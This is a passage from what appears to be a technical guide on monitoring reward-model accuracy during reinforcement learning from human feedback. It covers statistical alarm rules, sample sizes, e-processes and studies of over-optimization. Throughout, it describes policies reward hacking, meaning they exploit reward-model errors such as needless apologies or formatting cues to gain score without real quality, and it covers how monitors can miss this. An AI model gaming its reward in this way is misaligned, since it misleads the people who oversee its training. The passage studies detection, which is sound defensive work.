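Any error in the baseline lasts for the whole run. With 500 comparisons and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 1.3 points. If the baseline came out at 92.7% by chance, accuracy at every later checkpoint would appear to have fallen 2.7 points more than it had. The baseline should therefore use more labels than any single checkpoint.

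A large rise in accuracy also needs an explanation. *Icon²* (2025) treats a rapid climb in DPO's logged accuracy towards 100% as a sign that the model has found a shortcut. In its experiments, logged accuracy reached 97% by step 100 with one training set, compared with 71% with another. Reward-model accuracy is a different measure, but a jump in it can mean that monitoring data has leaked into the reward model's training, or that the reference labels now share the reward model's errors.

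The third option is to compare the model with people. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how Netflix monitors the judge models that check its short explanations of why it recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, and the majority verdict becomes the reference label. The team scores the judge and each rater against those labels, and requires

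judge's score ≥ raters' mean score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

The threshold adapts to difficulty because raters disagree more on harder samples, which widens the band. The team applies the rule separately to new titles, where a change is most likely to appear first. No alert fired during the five-week test, so automatic re-tuning has not been tested in live use. The weekly reviews still found recurring problems that the agreement scores didn't necessarily show, such as explanations that met every criterion but were confusing.

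This band has two weaknesses for monitoring a reward model. First, a standard deviation estimated from three raters is very uncertain. If they score 92%, 90% and 88%, the judge must score at least 86%. If they score 96%, 90% and 84%, the mean is the same, but the judge needs only 78%. Second, an exploit that confuses people would widen the band just when the team needs it to be narrow.

The comparison also favours the raters, because each one helps decide the majority label. If three raters are each independently right 80% of the time, each will agree with the majority on 84% of items, while an equally accurate judge outside the panel will agree on 74%. Comparing each rater with the other raters' labels removes this advantage. For most runs, it is best to use a human band to check the source of labels and a drop from baseline to trigger the alarm.

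### Rules based on confidence intervals

A measured drop in accuracy includes sampling error, so the alarm rule should use the drop's confidence interval. Suppose accuracy is 90% on 500 baseline comparisons and 85% on 500 new ones. The 90% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 8.4 points. If the team tolerates a drop of up to 3 points, an alarm requires the whole interval to be above 3, and an all-clear requires the whole interval to be below 3. This interval includes 3, so the sensible response is to collect more labels.

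In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) use a three-way rule like this with Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. They trained two policies of 7–8 billion parameters, rewarding responses to harmful prompts with 1 minus that probability. They were concerned about confident misses, which are harmful responses that Jev passes as safe with at least 93% confidence. Systems that send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge would never recheck these responses.

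Their protocol has four stages:

1. Before training, fix the question put to the judge and the confidence threshold.
2. Test the judge on responses with human labels to see which way it errs.
3. During training, measure whether confident misses become more common.
4. Have people check a sample of responses from the end of the run.

In the third stage, a run passes if the 95% interval for the change in confident misses is entirely below zero and fails if it is entirely above zero. If the interval includes zero, the human check determines the result. Lee and colleagues fixed only the first stage's rule in advance and based the others on the results of their experiments, so those results don't independently test the protocol.

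The protocol measures the share of harmful responses that the judge misses separately from the amount of missed harm. In the main Llama run, the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. But the policy produced far fewer harmful responses, so confident misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts. An alarm based only on the share of harmful responses missed would have suggested exploitation while missed harm was falling.

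Confident misses fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Seven of these runs passed and four needed the human check. In the two runs where the team rounded the probability to a reward of 0 or 1, confident misses rose from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74%. Both runs failed, but a team looking only at a standard safety benchmark would have accepted this reward, because the success rate of attacks on it had fallen from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

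The same distinction applies to accuracy within a stratum. Suppose 500 of 1,000 comparisons are easy early in a run, and the reward model gets 10% of them wrong. Later, 200 of 1,000 are easy and it gets 15% of those wrong. Accuracy on easy comparisons has fallen by 5 points, but gross errors have gone from 50 to 30 per 1,000 comparisons. The fall in accuracy still deserves investigation, but it is less urgent than if gross errors had also risen.

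### How many comparisons each check needs

To detect a fall from accuracy p₁ to p₂, a team needs about

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

comparisons at baseline and the same number again at the checkpoint. The value z_α sets the false-alarm rate and z_β sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a fall of that size. For a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and 80% power, they are 1.645 and 0.842.

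For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 540 comparisons for each accuracy measurement. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,200, because results near 50% vary more. The last column of the table applies the correction explained below for 80 tests in one run.

| Fall in accuracy | Comparisons each time, one test | Comparisons each time, 80 tests |
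|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 538 | 1,440 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,206 | 3,228 |
| 90% to 80% | 155 | 414 |
| 60% to 50% | 303 | 811 |
| 90% to 85%, with 15% of labels wrong | 1,825 | 4,886 |

The last row shows the effect of label noise. When 15% of labels are wrong at random, the same fall in accuracy appears as a drop from 78% to 74.5%, and detecting it takes more than three times as many comparisons.

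A larger baseline reduces the number of comparisons needed at each checkpoint. With 2,000 baseline comparisons, each checkpoint needs only about 355 to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% in a single test. The larger baseline is usually worthwhile because the team reuses it at every checkpoint.

If the budget is fixed, the formula can be solved for the smallest fall a team can reliably detect, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests for comparisons between models. With 200 comparisons at baseline and 200 at the checkpoint, the smallest detectable fall from a baseline of 90% is about 9 points. A team with this budget should know before training that it can't reliably detect a 3-point fall.

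The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but comparisons from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If each prompt supplies four comparisons whose results have a correlation of 0.2, the team needs 1.6 times as many comparisons (1 + 3 × 0.2), which raises the requirement from 540 to about 860. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the variance from a pilot and then adding a margin. The team can run this pilot on the starting policy and keep the data as its baseline.

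When the same comparisons are scored twice, a paired test is appropriate because it is more sensitive than a test that treats the results as independent samples. Suppose a team retrains its reward model and rescores an anchor set of 500 comparisons. Thirty change from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 3.6 points. McNemar's test uses only these 42 changes and gives z = (30 − 12)/√42 = 2.8, which is strong evidence of a real change. If accuracy was about 75%, a test for independent samples would give z = 1.3, which is weak evidence. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used McNemar's test on 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs to look for biases in language models' decisions and detected effects as small as 1.5 points.

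### The cost of repeated looks

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test separately. A run with 20 checkpoints and four strata involves 80 tests, so a healthy run will produce 80 × 0.05, or four, false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98%. A team that averages four false alarms per run will soon ignore the alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 80 tests, each has a significance level of 0.05/80, or 0.0625%, and the chance of any false alarm in the run is at most 5%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% then takes 1,440 labeled comparisons instead of 540. Dropping two of the four strata from the alarm reduces this only to about 1,300, so raising the smallest fall the alarm is designed to detect is a better way to reduce labeling.

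Another common fix is to require two bad checkpoints in a row. With four strata and 20 checkpoints, there are 76 consecutive pairs. If the results were independent, a 5% test would raise a false alarm twice in a row 0.25% of the time, or about 0.2 times per run. But both tests use the same baseline, so their results are correlated. If the baseline is as small as each checkpoint's batch, the expected number of false alarms is about 0.9 per run.

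Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, tested a rule of this kind for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. The rule stops a job when its evaluation score falls twice in a row. They report that 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were exploiting the reward, that it caught 99.3% of such jobs, and that it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy ones. A rule that instead stopped jobs when the training loss levelled off caught 38.3% of the exploiting jobs and wrongly stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones.

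All of these jobs were simulated, without a policy or reward model. Zhang and colleagues defined exploitation as a synthetic score that peaks 55–75% of the way through training and then falls, while healthy scores rise, with some noise, until the end. The rule tests for almost exactly the difference that the simulator created, so the high figures are not surprising. Performance also depended on noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.12, the rule caught 69.6% of exploiting jobs and wrongly stopped 14.0% of healthy ones.

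EvalStop's rule would work badly on an accuracy curve. A healthy reward model's accuracy may stay level, and three readings from the same distribution have a one-in-six chance of appearing in falling order, which would trigger the rule. Twenty checkpoints contain 18 sets of three consecutive readings, so a level curve would produce about three false alarms per stratum. EvalStop also monitors quality itself, so it can't trigger before quality has started to fall.

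The share of alarms that are real depends on how common exploitation is. In the main simulation, 60% of the reinforcement learning jobs were exploiting the reward. If only 5% were, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, 78% of stopped jobs would be exploiting it. At a noise level of 0.05, the rule caught 88.9% of exploiting jobs and wrongly stopped 7.2% of the others. With those rates, and 5% of jobs exploiting the reward, only 39% of stopped jobs would be exploiting it.

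### Cumulative sums and e-processes

Testing each checkpoint separately ignores the earlier ones, so several moderate falls in a row may never trigger an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart adds them up. After each checkpoint, the team calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + A₀ − Aₜ − k)

where A₀ is the baseline accuracy, Aₜ is the current accuracy and k is an allowance, usually half the fall the team wants to detect. Suppose the baseline is 90%, k is 2.5 points and the alarm level is 5. Readings of 87%, 86%, 85% and 86% give sums of 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 6, so the alarm goes off at the fourth checkpoint. A rule that requires a fall of more than 5 points would never have fired.

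The alarm level is hard to choose because it has to come from healthy runs or simulations of them, and it controls false alarms only for runs of about the same length. An e-process avoids this problem. It works like a bet against the claim that accuracy is still healthy. The stake grows when the reward model is wrong and shrinks when it is right, with the odds set so that the stake isn't expected to grow while the claim is true. If accuracy stays healthy, a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 1-in-80 chance of ever reaching 80, by Ville's inequality. This bound holds however often the team checks, so statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

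Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared these methods on a model judge whose behaviour sometimes changed. A standard test repeated after every new score gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. A cumulative-sum test reduced false alarms to 8% and 3%, but detected a subtle change in only 8% and 40% of streams. The e-process gave false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams in both datasets and detected the change in 97% and 83%.

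The following algorithm adapts Li's formulas to reward-model accuracy. The example uses a stratum with 90% baseline accuracy in a run with four strata and 20 checkpoints.

1. Subtract a tolerance from the baseline to get the lowest healthy accuracy, q. With a tolerance of 3 points, q is 87%.
2. Choose an accuracy p that should definitely cause an alarm, such as 80%. The multiplier for a correct ranking is p/q, or 0.92. For a wrong one it is (1 − p)/(1 − q), or 1.54. For a tie it is the average of the two, 1.23.
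3. Split a stake of 1 equally into 20 accounts, one for each checkpoint.
4. At each checkpoint, open the next account. For every new comparison, multiply all open accounts by the multiplier for its result.
5. Add up all 20 accounts, including those not yet open. Raise an alarm if the total reaches 4/0.05, or 80. Otherwise continue to the next checkpoint.

Each of the four strata has at most a 1-in-80 chance of a false alarm over the whole run, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. The accounts are separate because a single stake would shrink during a long healthy period and then take a long time to recover. If accuracy drops to 80%, the account opened at that checkpoint should raise the alarm after about 390 comparisons, or two batches of 200. If accuracy drops to 75%, the alarm should come after about 165.

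Small falls in accuracy still take many comparisons to detect. These multipliers will not reliably detect a fall to 85%, because the stake grows only when accuracy is below about 84%. Setting p to 85% fixes this, but detection then takes about 4,300 comparisons. Li's version adjusts the bet size using past results, so nobody has to choose p in advance.

The guarantee requires that, in a healthy run, each new comparison succeed with probability at least q, regardless of earlier results. Repeating a prompt that the reward model has already failed on breaks this condition, so the algorithm should use one comparison per prompt and new prompts at every checkpoint. An alarm is evidence only that accuracy has fallen, not that the policy is exploiting the reward model.

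### Checking the source of the labels

If a judge model supplies the reference labels, a change in the judge can look like a change in the reward model. The provider may update the judge without notice. Li's main contribution is a way to tell the two changes apart. The judge regularly re-scores a human-labeled anchor set, and a separate e-process tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. Only a change in the judge can affect this gap.

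When both alarms go off, the method attributes the change to the judge unless the judge's alarm comes much later than the alarm on new items. Li tested this by replaying stored scores from two public datasets, with a change a quarter of the way through each stream. A stricter scoring prompt made the judge score more harshly, which looked like a decline in the system it was judging. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 120 on the other.

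The result depended on re-scoring enough items. In a test with a larger, simulated change on the first dataset, the method reached the correct verdict in all 60 runs when it used 200 fixed items and re-scored one for every five new items. With 50 fixed items and one re-scored for every 20 new ones, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 runs. Li also found that a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic detected it in over 70% of runs at the same labelling rate. This supports using a separate alarm for each stratum.

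These experiments involved no reinforcement learning and, like any anchor set, Li's can't reveal that a policy has learned to fool an unchanged judge.

Adding another model judge may not help either. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Two other safety classifiers confidently passed 15 and 16 of those 30, when each would have passed about three if its errors were independent of Jev's. Among responses from late in training, Lee and colleagues found ten that people had labelled harmful and Jev had confidently passed. The model meant to recheck uncertain cases caught none of them, and two frontier models both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

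That sample is small and its labels are uncertain, because there was no case among the ten that both human annotators labeled harmful. The result is still a good reason not to treat agreement between two model judges as independent confirmation. A decision to pause an expensive run should be based on human labels or checkable answers.

When a judge changes, the team should test the existing threshold before replacing it. Jev's new version agreed with the old one on 98–99% of verdicts, and the old confidence threshold of 0.93 still met the required accuracy. Recalculating the threshold would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two items out of 100. Rescoring all 4,324 test items cost only $0.14.

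### A two-level rule for a sample run

An example run has 10,000 steps, a frozen reward model, and a checkpoint every 500 steps. Some comparisons are between two responses from the current policy, and others are between a response from the current policy and one from the starting policy. Each type is split into easy and hard comparisons, which gives four strata. The reward model's baseline accuracy is 90% on easy comparisons and 60% on hard ones. At each checkpoint, a model judge labels 1,000 comparisons of each type, and an unrelated model sorts them by difficulty. Three people each rate a random 50 of them.

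**Investigate** if any of these happens:

- the total stake in any stratum reaches 80
- the judge's verdicts change significantly on 300 baseline comparisons with human labels, which it re-scores at every checkpoint
- agreement between the judge and the human majority over the last five checkpoints is 10 points below its starting value

Training should **pause** if people then label 300 new comparisons from the affected stratum and the results confirm the problem. For easy comparisons, the whole 90% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy must lie above 3 percentage points. For hard comparisons, where accuracy often drops for reasons other than exploitation, the whole 90% interval for accuracy itself must lie below 50%, which means a measured accuracy of about 45% or less.

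If at least 200 comparisons at each checkpoint are easy, a drop in accuracy on them from 90% to 80% should trigger an investigation after about two checkpoints. The 300 human labels would then confirm the drop about 78% of the time. For hard comparisons, the threshold is 57%, and detecting a drop to 50% would take about 750 comparisons, or about two checkpoints.

The model labels are cheap, at an estimated $840 for the run. Showing each comparison in both orders brings the total to about 180,000 model calls. Li's calls to a strong judge model cost $0.00156 each for about 600 tokens of input. The estimate assumes that these calls cost three times as much because they contain two responses.

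People are the main expense. Assuming three minutes per rating and pay of $30 an hour, the costs are as follows.

| Item | Human ratings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 baseline comparisons, three raters each | 900 | $1,350 |
| 50 comparisons at each of 20 checkpoints | 3,000 | $4,500 |
| Model calls | – | $840 |
| Total without an investigation | 3,900 | $6,690 |
| Each investigation | 900 | $1,350 |

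Monitoring the run costs about $8,000 with one investigation. Having three people rate all 42,000 comparisons would cost about $189,000. Rating Netflix's 300 explanations a week for a year would require at least 46,800 ratings.

The delay before a pause matters as much as the cost. Suppose accuracy starts to fall only when true quality peaks, at step 5,000, and the alarm comes at about step 6,000. If people need a day to label the 300 comparisons and the run covers 1,000 steps in that time, the pause would come at about step 7,000, or 40% past the peak. Under the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, the policy would still have about 93% of its greatest improvement.

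## Why a policy can exploit a reward model whose accuracy looks good

Even with well-chosen thresholds, accuracy can look good while the reward model has an error that ruins the policy. In the earlier example, the reward model always scores responses with needless apologies above ordinary responses, although people prefer the ordinary ones. When 1% of a policy's responses contain this exploit, accuracy falls from 75% to 73.5%. With 500 labeled comparisons, the standard error is 1.9 points, which is larger than the 1.5-point drop. Detecting the drop reliably would take about 10,700 comparisons at baseline and another 10,700 at the checkpoint.

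When the same reward model picks the best of 64 responses, it picks an exploit whenever at least one response contains one. If 1% of responses contain an exploit, the probability of that is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

Accuracy gives every pair the same weight, but optimization selects for the highest-scoring responses, however rare they are. Only about 10 of 500 random pairs include a response from the top 1% of scores, but the highest-scoring of 64 random responses comes from that top 1% nearly half the time.

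Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-64 sampling can. An exploit that appears in one of every 10,000 responses lowers accuracy by about 0.015 percentage points, which is too little to detect with a batch of any practical size. Yet a policy can use that exploit in every response at a KL divergence of only ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats, from the initial policy. That is little more than the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues trained towards.

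As reinforcement learning makes the exploit more common, it appears in more of the fresh comparisons, so monitoring is more likely to detect it. However, within-policy accuracy can recover once nearly every response is an exploit. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy, so accuracy on random pairs of the policy's responses stays at 73.5% however large n becomes. A team that uses best-of-n should therefore label comparisons between the winning responses and ordinary ones.

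### Regressional Goodhart

Some reward-model errors do not make a policy worse. Suppose the score is r = q + z, where q is true quality and z is noise independent of quality. A response with a very high score probably has positive noise, so on average its true quality is lower than its score. This is called regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean.

If quality and noise are normally distributed around zero with variances σ_q² and σ_z², the expected quality of a response with score r is

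r × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_z²).

The fraction is the share of any gain in score that is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use it as their measure of over-optimization and calculate numerically how it depends on accuracy. The arcsine formula for accuracy with normally distributed scores also gives an exact answer:

real share = sin²[(A − 0.5) × 180°]

where A is the accuracy. At 75% accuracy half of each gain is real, and at 65% about a fifth is.

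With this kind of noise and 75% accuracy, choosing the best of n responses by score gives 71% of the improvement that choosing by true quality would, for any n. The next table shows that an exploit behaves very differently. True quality is measured in standard deviations from the average ordinary response, and the exploit's is set at −3. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of choosing an exploit | Quality with noise only | Quality with noise and a 1% exploit |
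|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 4% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% | 1.66 | −0.55 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 92% | 2.00 | −2.62 |

When the reward model has only noise, quality keeps rising. When it has the exploit, quality peaks at about 9 responses and then collapses. The two reward models have accuracies of 75% and 73.5%, so accuracy hardly distinguishes them.

Wen and colleagues saw both patterns. With one reward model as the true reward, quality barely fell even under heavy best-of-n optimization, but with another, quality fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, although the proxies had similar accuracies. They suspect the second case involves errors other than independent noise.

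### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

In the available experiments with real reward models, accuracy predicts the outcome fairly well when optimization is weak and less well when it is strong.

To make true reward easy to measure, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 combinations, they divided the gain in true reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the true reward directly. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty.

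The reported correlations between reward-model accuracy and policy quality seem too large to call weak, as the paper does. But proxy reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality, which is a problem for anyone relying on an accuracy threshold. The set-up may also make accuracy look more useful than it is, because random label flips produce errors that resemble independent noise, the case in which accuracy works best.

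*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) found a larger difference between the two kinds of optimization. In its benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The paper also used 113 reward models to each select the best of 16 responses on seven tests of maths, coding and other skills. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results.

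Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models in PPO, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models produced worse policies. But among reward models from the policy's own lineage, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO on the same preferences, which averaged 60.3. However, these results come from the best checkpoint of each run. A less accurate reward model could have made performance peak earlier or decline more steeply afterwards without changing the reported score, so extra accuracy may still protect against over-optimization.

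The best evidence in favour of accuracy comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, in which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) judged the final policies by people's votes. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nine reward models scored these responses, and each model's scores determined the preferred and rejected responses used to train one policy with DPO. Over six days, users of the website Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons between the nine resulting policies and three unmodified models.

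The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model, and four of the reward models produced no improvement. Among the human-preference measures that Frick and colleagues tried, plain accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human comparisons best predicted these ratings. How well a reward model reproduced people's overall ranking of 20 language models had almost no predictive value. A reward model can evidently get such a ranking right while misjudging many individual responses, and during training it scores individual responses.

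Frick and colleagues tested only nine reward models, so the 95% confidence interval for their highest reported correlation for accuracy, 0.80, runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. Their form of DPO also used each reward model only once, on responses from the starting policy, so the policy could not find new errors over many updates. They warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. Their DPO setup still selects for errors to some extent, because it uses the highest-scoring of 16 responses as the preferred one. If an exploit appeared in 1% of responses and always outscored the rest, it would be selected for about 15% of prompts.

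### Which comparisons predict best

The correlation of 0.80 came from accuracy on each reward model's weaker categories. Frick and colleagues measured accuracy separately on six kinds of prompt, including coding, maths and easy requests, and put the results on a common scale. They then summarized each reward model by its lowest score, its highest and various points between. In nearly every case, summaries closer to the lowest score predicted the votes better. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. This is a reason to plot accuracy on the worst task type next to the average when monitoring a reward model. With few labels per type, however, the lowest figure will often be low by chance.

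How well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimization also depends on the quality of the responses being compared. Wen and colleagues ranked several responses to each prompt by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted the outcome best when the better response came from the top and the worse one from the middle. They attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy further towards responses with high true reward. A team running PPO should therefore include comparisons of very good responses with decent ones in its batches, even though such comparisons are hard to label.

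Which language model wrote the responses mattered less. For PPO, accuracy on responses from the model being trained had the highest correlation with the outcome, at 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the benchmark's original responses and 0.53 for Vicuna-7B's. For best-of-n, the same model's responses gave the lowest correlation, at 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original responses. Many of these differences are close to the margin of error. All the responses came from models as they were before training, so the result is weak evidence about fresh comparisons later in a run.

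Test prompts also have to match those used in training, at least for PPO. As Wen and colleagues replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases, accuracy became steadily less predictive of PPO results. PPO's results on maths had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy on maths prompts, but 0.31 with accuracy on safety prompts. They suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects the others. If so, an exploit could begin on one type of prompt and damage responses to another, and measuring accuracy on the damaged type might not reveal where the exploit started.

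Expected calibration error, an alternative to accuracy for evaluating reward models, correlated only weakly with best-of-n results (0.17) and PPO results (0.06). Good calibration during a run, like that of Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, is therefore poor evidence that the reward will produce a good policy.

### A good reward model for the wrong policy

Some of the highest-scoring reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments produced poor policies. These reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu family. Performance dropped significantly even though both families descend from the same base model, and a second KL penalty setting didn't remove the gap. Performance also dropped when a reward model's training prompts all came from a different collection than the PPO prompts.

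Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and train their own. Their experiments don't establish why it matters whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. A reward model from another family may misjudge patterns particular to the policy's responses. Fresh comparisons of those responses would reveal this, but a benchmark built from 20 different models' responses might not.

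Razin and colleagues also trained several small language models with each of four public reward models, and found that the best reward model depended on the starting policy. In their theory, this happens because a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses but nearly equal scores to another's.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still teach slowly if its scores have little spread. Razin and colleagues prove a limit on how fast a policy can learn under policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

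V^(−1/3)

where V is the variance of the scores for one prompt under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The limit applies to true reward as well as to the reward model's score. Accuracy does not appear in it.

Suppose you divide every score by 10. The ranking and the accuracy stay the same, but V falls by a factor of 100, and the minimum training time becomes 4.6 times as long. (An algorithm such as GRPO, which divides scores by their spread within each group, would cancel out a uniform change like this one. It can't restore differences that are lost in rounding or noise.)

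A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training on some perfectly accurate reward model improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, while training on some almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one very good response a much higher score than everything else and ranks the rest wrongly. This reverses the exploit example, where a single response at the top of the score range also decided the outcome. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response.

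The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a high-quality reward model standing in for true preferences. Razin and colleagues compressed this true reward's scores without changing their order, which gave a reward with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. They compared it with the five reward models trained on different mixtures of response pairs, which had 59–66% accuracy on the policy's own responses and variances of 0.31–0.63. The perfectly accurate reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, even the unaltered true reward did worse than one of the learned reward models.

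After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial reward, which combines perfect accuracy with very low variance, and Razin and colleagues say the relationship depends on which reward models one compares.

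These results are about the speed of learning, and slow learning is not the same as exploitation. Accuracy becomes more important in longer runs. True reward levelled off sooner when policies were trained on the learned reward models than when they were trained on the true reward, and in some cases it could decline. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. Among the four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark accuracy had the highest variance for every policy. Its score rose the most during training, but that didn't lead to higher true reward.

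High reward variance combined with low accuracy is therefore the dangerous case, because the policy moves quickly in a direction that people don't want. If accuracy is high but the scores vary little, a stalled policy probably needs a reward that distinguishes more clearly between responses. Logging the variance together with accuracy lets a team tell these cases apart.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

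Two judges can agree with people equally often and still respond to different features. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who has frozen during a presentation and asks for support. One response is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, and the other is clinical and uses a single paragraph. A judge that prefers the sympathetic response because of its bullet points gets the comparison right, but a policy trained against that judge will learn to write bullet points.

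Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B, a general language model, with RRM-32B, a specialized judge. Their accuracies on three preference benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

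Both judges write out their reasoning, so Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison and decide whether the judge's reasoning matched it. On HelpSteer3, one of three benchmarks, the reasoning behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts did not match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B's rate was also higher on the other two benchmarks, by 17 and 26 points.

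Across all the judges Lai and colleagues used for training, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the final policy's average performance, depending on the benchmark. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasoning also matched, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. But these figures come from only a handful of judges, some of which the researchers had trained to do well on this kind of check. On HelpSteer3, the judges' ordinary accuracies also all lay between 73% and 76%, which is too narrow a range to predict much.

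Training a judge for accuracy alone can make its reasoning worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the model only when both its verdict and its reasons were right reduced that share to 29.2%. A policy trained with the resulting judge also scored higher, averaging 61.7 compared with 59.4.

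A monitoring team could run the same check on a sample of the judge's correct verdicts. If more of them begin to depend on length or formatting, the reward model may soon make more errors, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Nobody appears to have tested this during a training run. The check works only for judges that explain their verdicts, and the explanation may not reflect what determined the verdict.

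### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

The most recent study of the question found that a more accurate reward model, or judge, can even produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Thinking" judges wrote their reasoning before each verdict, and "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter evaluator, called Gold, labeled the judges' training data and rated the final policies. The policies trained by online DPO, in which the judge repeatedly compares new pairs of responses from the current policy.

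At every size, thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than answer-only judges did when comparing stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from Gold. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, and in five settings the 95% interval excluded zero. Ratings also fell further after the peak for policies trained with thinking judges, by 130 points on average compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

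The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. Another comparison avoids this problem by using checkpoints of a single thinking judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step checkpoint was better than the one trained with the 300-step checkpoint.

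Which judge produces the better policy also depends on how long the policy trains. With a trained 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the policy reached a rating of 803 and then dropped to 501 by step 460. With a less accurate, untrained version of the same judge, the policy never rated as high, but it was at 542 at step 460. Larger policies also peaked earlier under a trained thinking judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end. A schedule of checks that suits a small pilot could therefore be too slow for the full-sized policy.

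All these ratings depend on Gold, which was trained on Reddit votes on stories written by people and matched 79% of held-out votes. Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare the best policies from two of the settings. On the usual Elo scale, Gold's ratings imply that the answer-only policies should win about 69% and 82% of the time, but they won 17 of 40 comparisons in one setting and 25 of 40 in the other, or 52.5% overall. Choosing each policy's best checkpoint by Gold's rating may explain part of the difference. Either way, it is uncertain whether the two kinds of judge would rank the same way under a different evaluator.

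### Comparing reward models and following one

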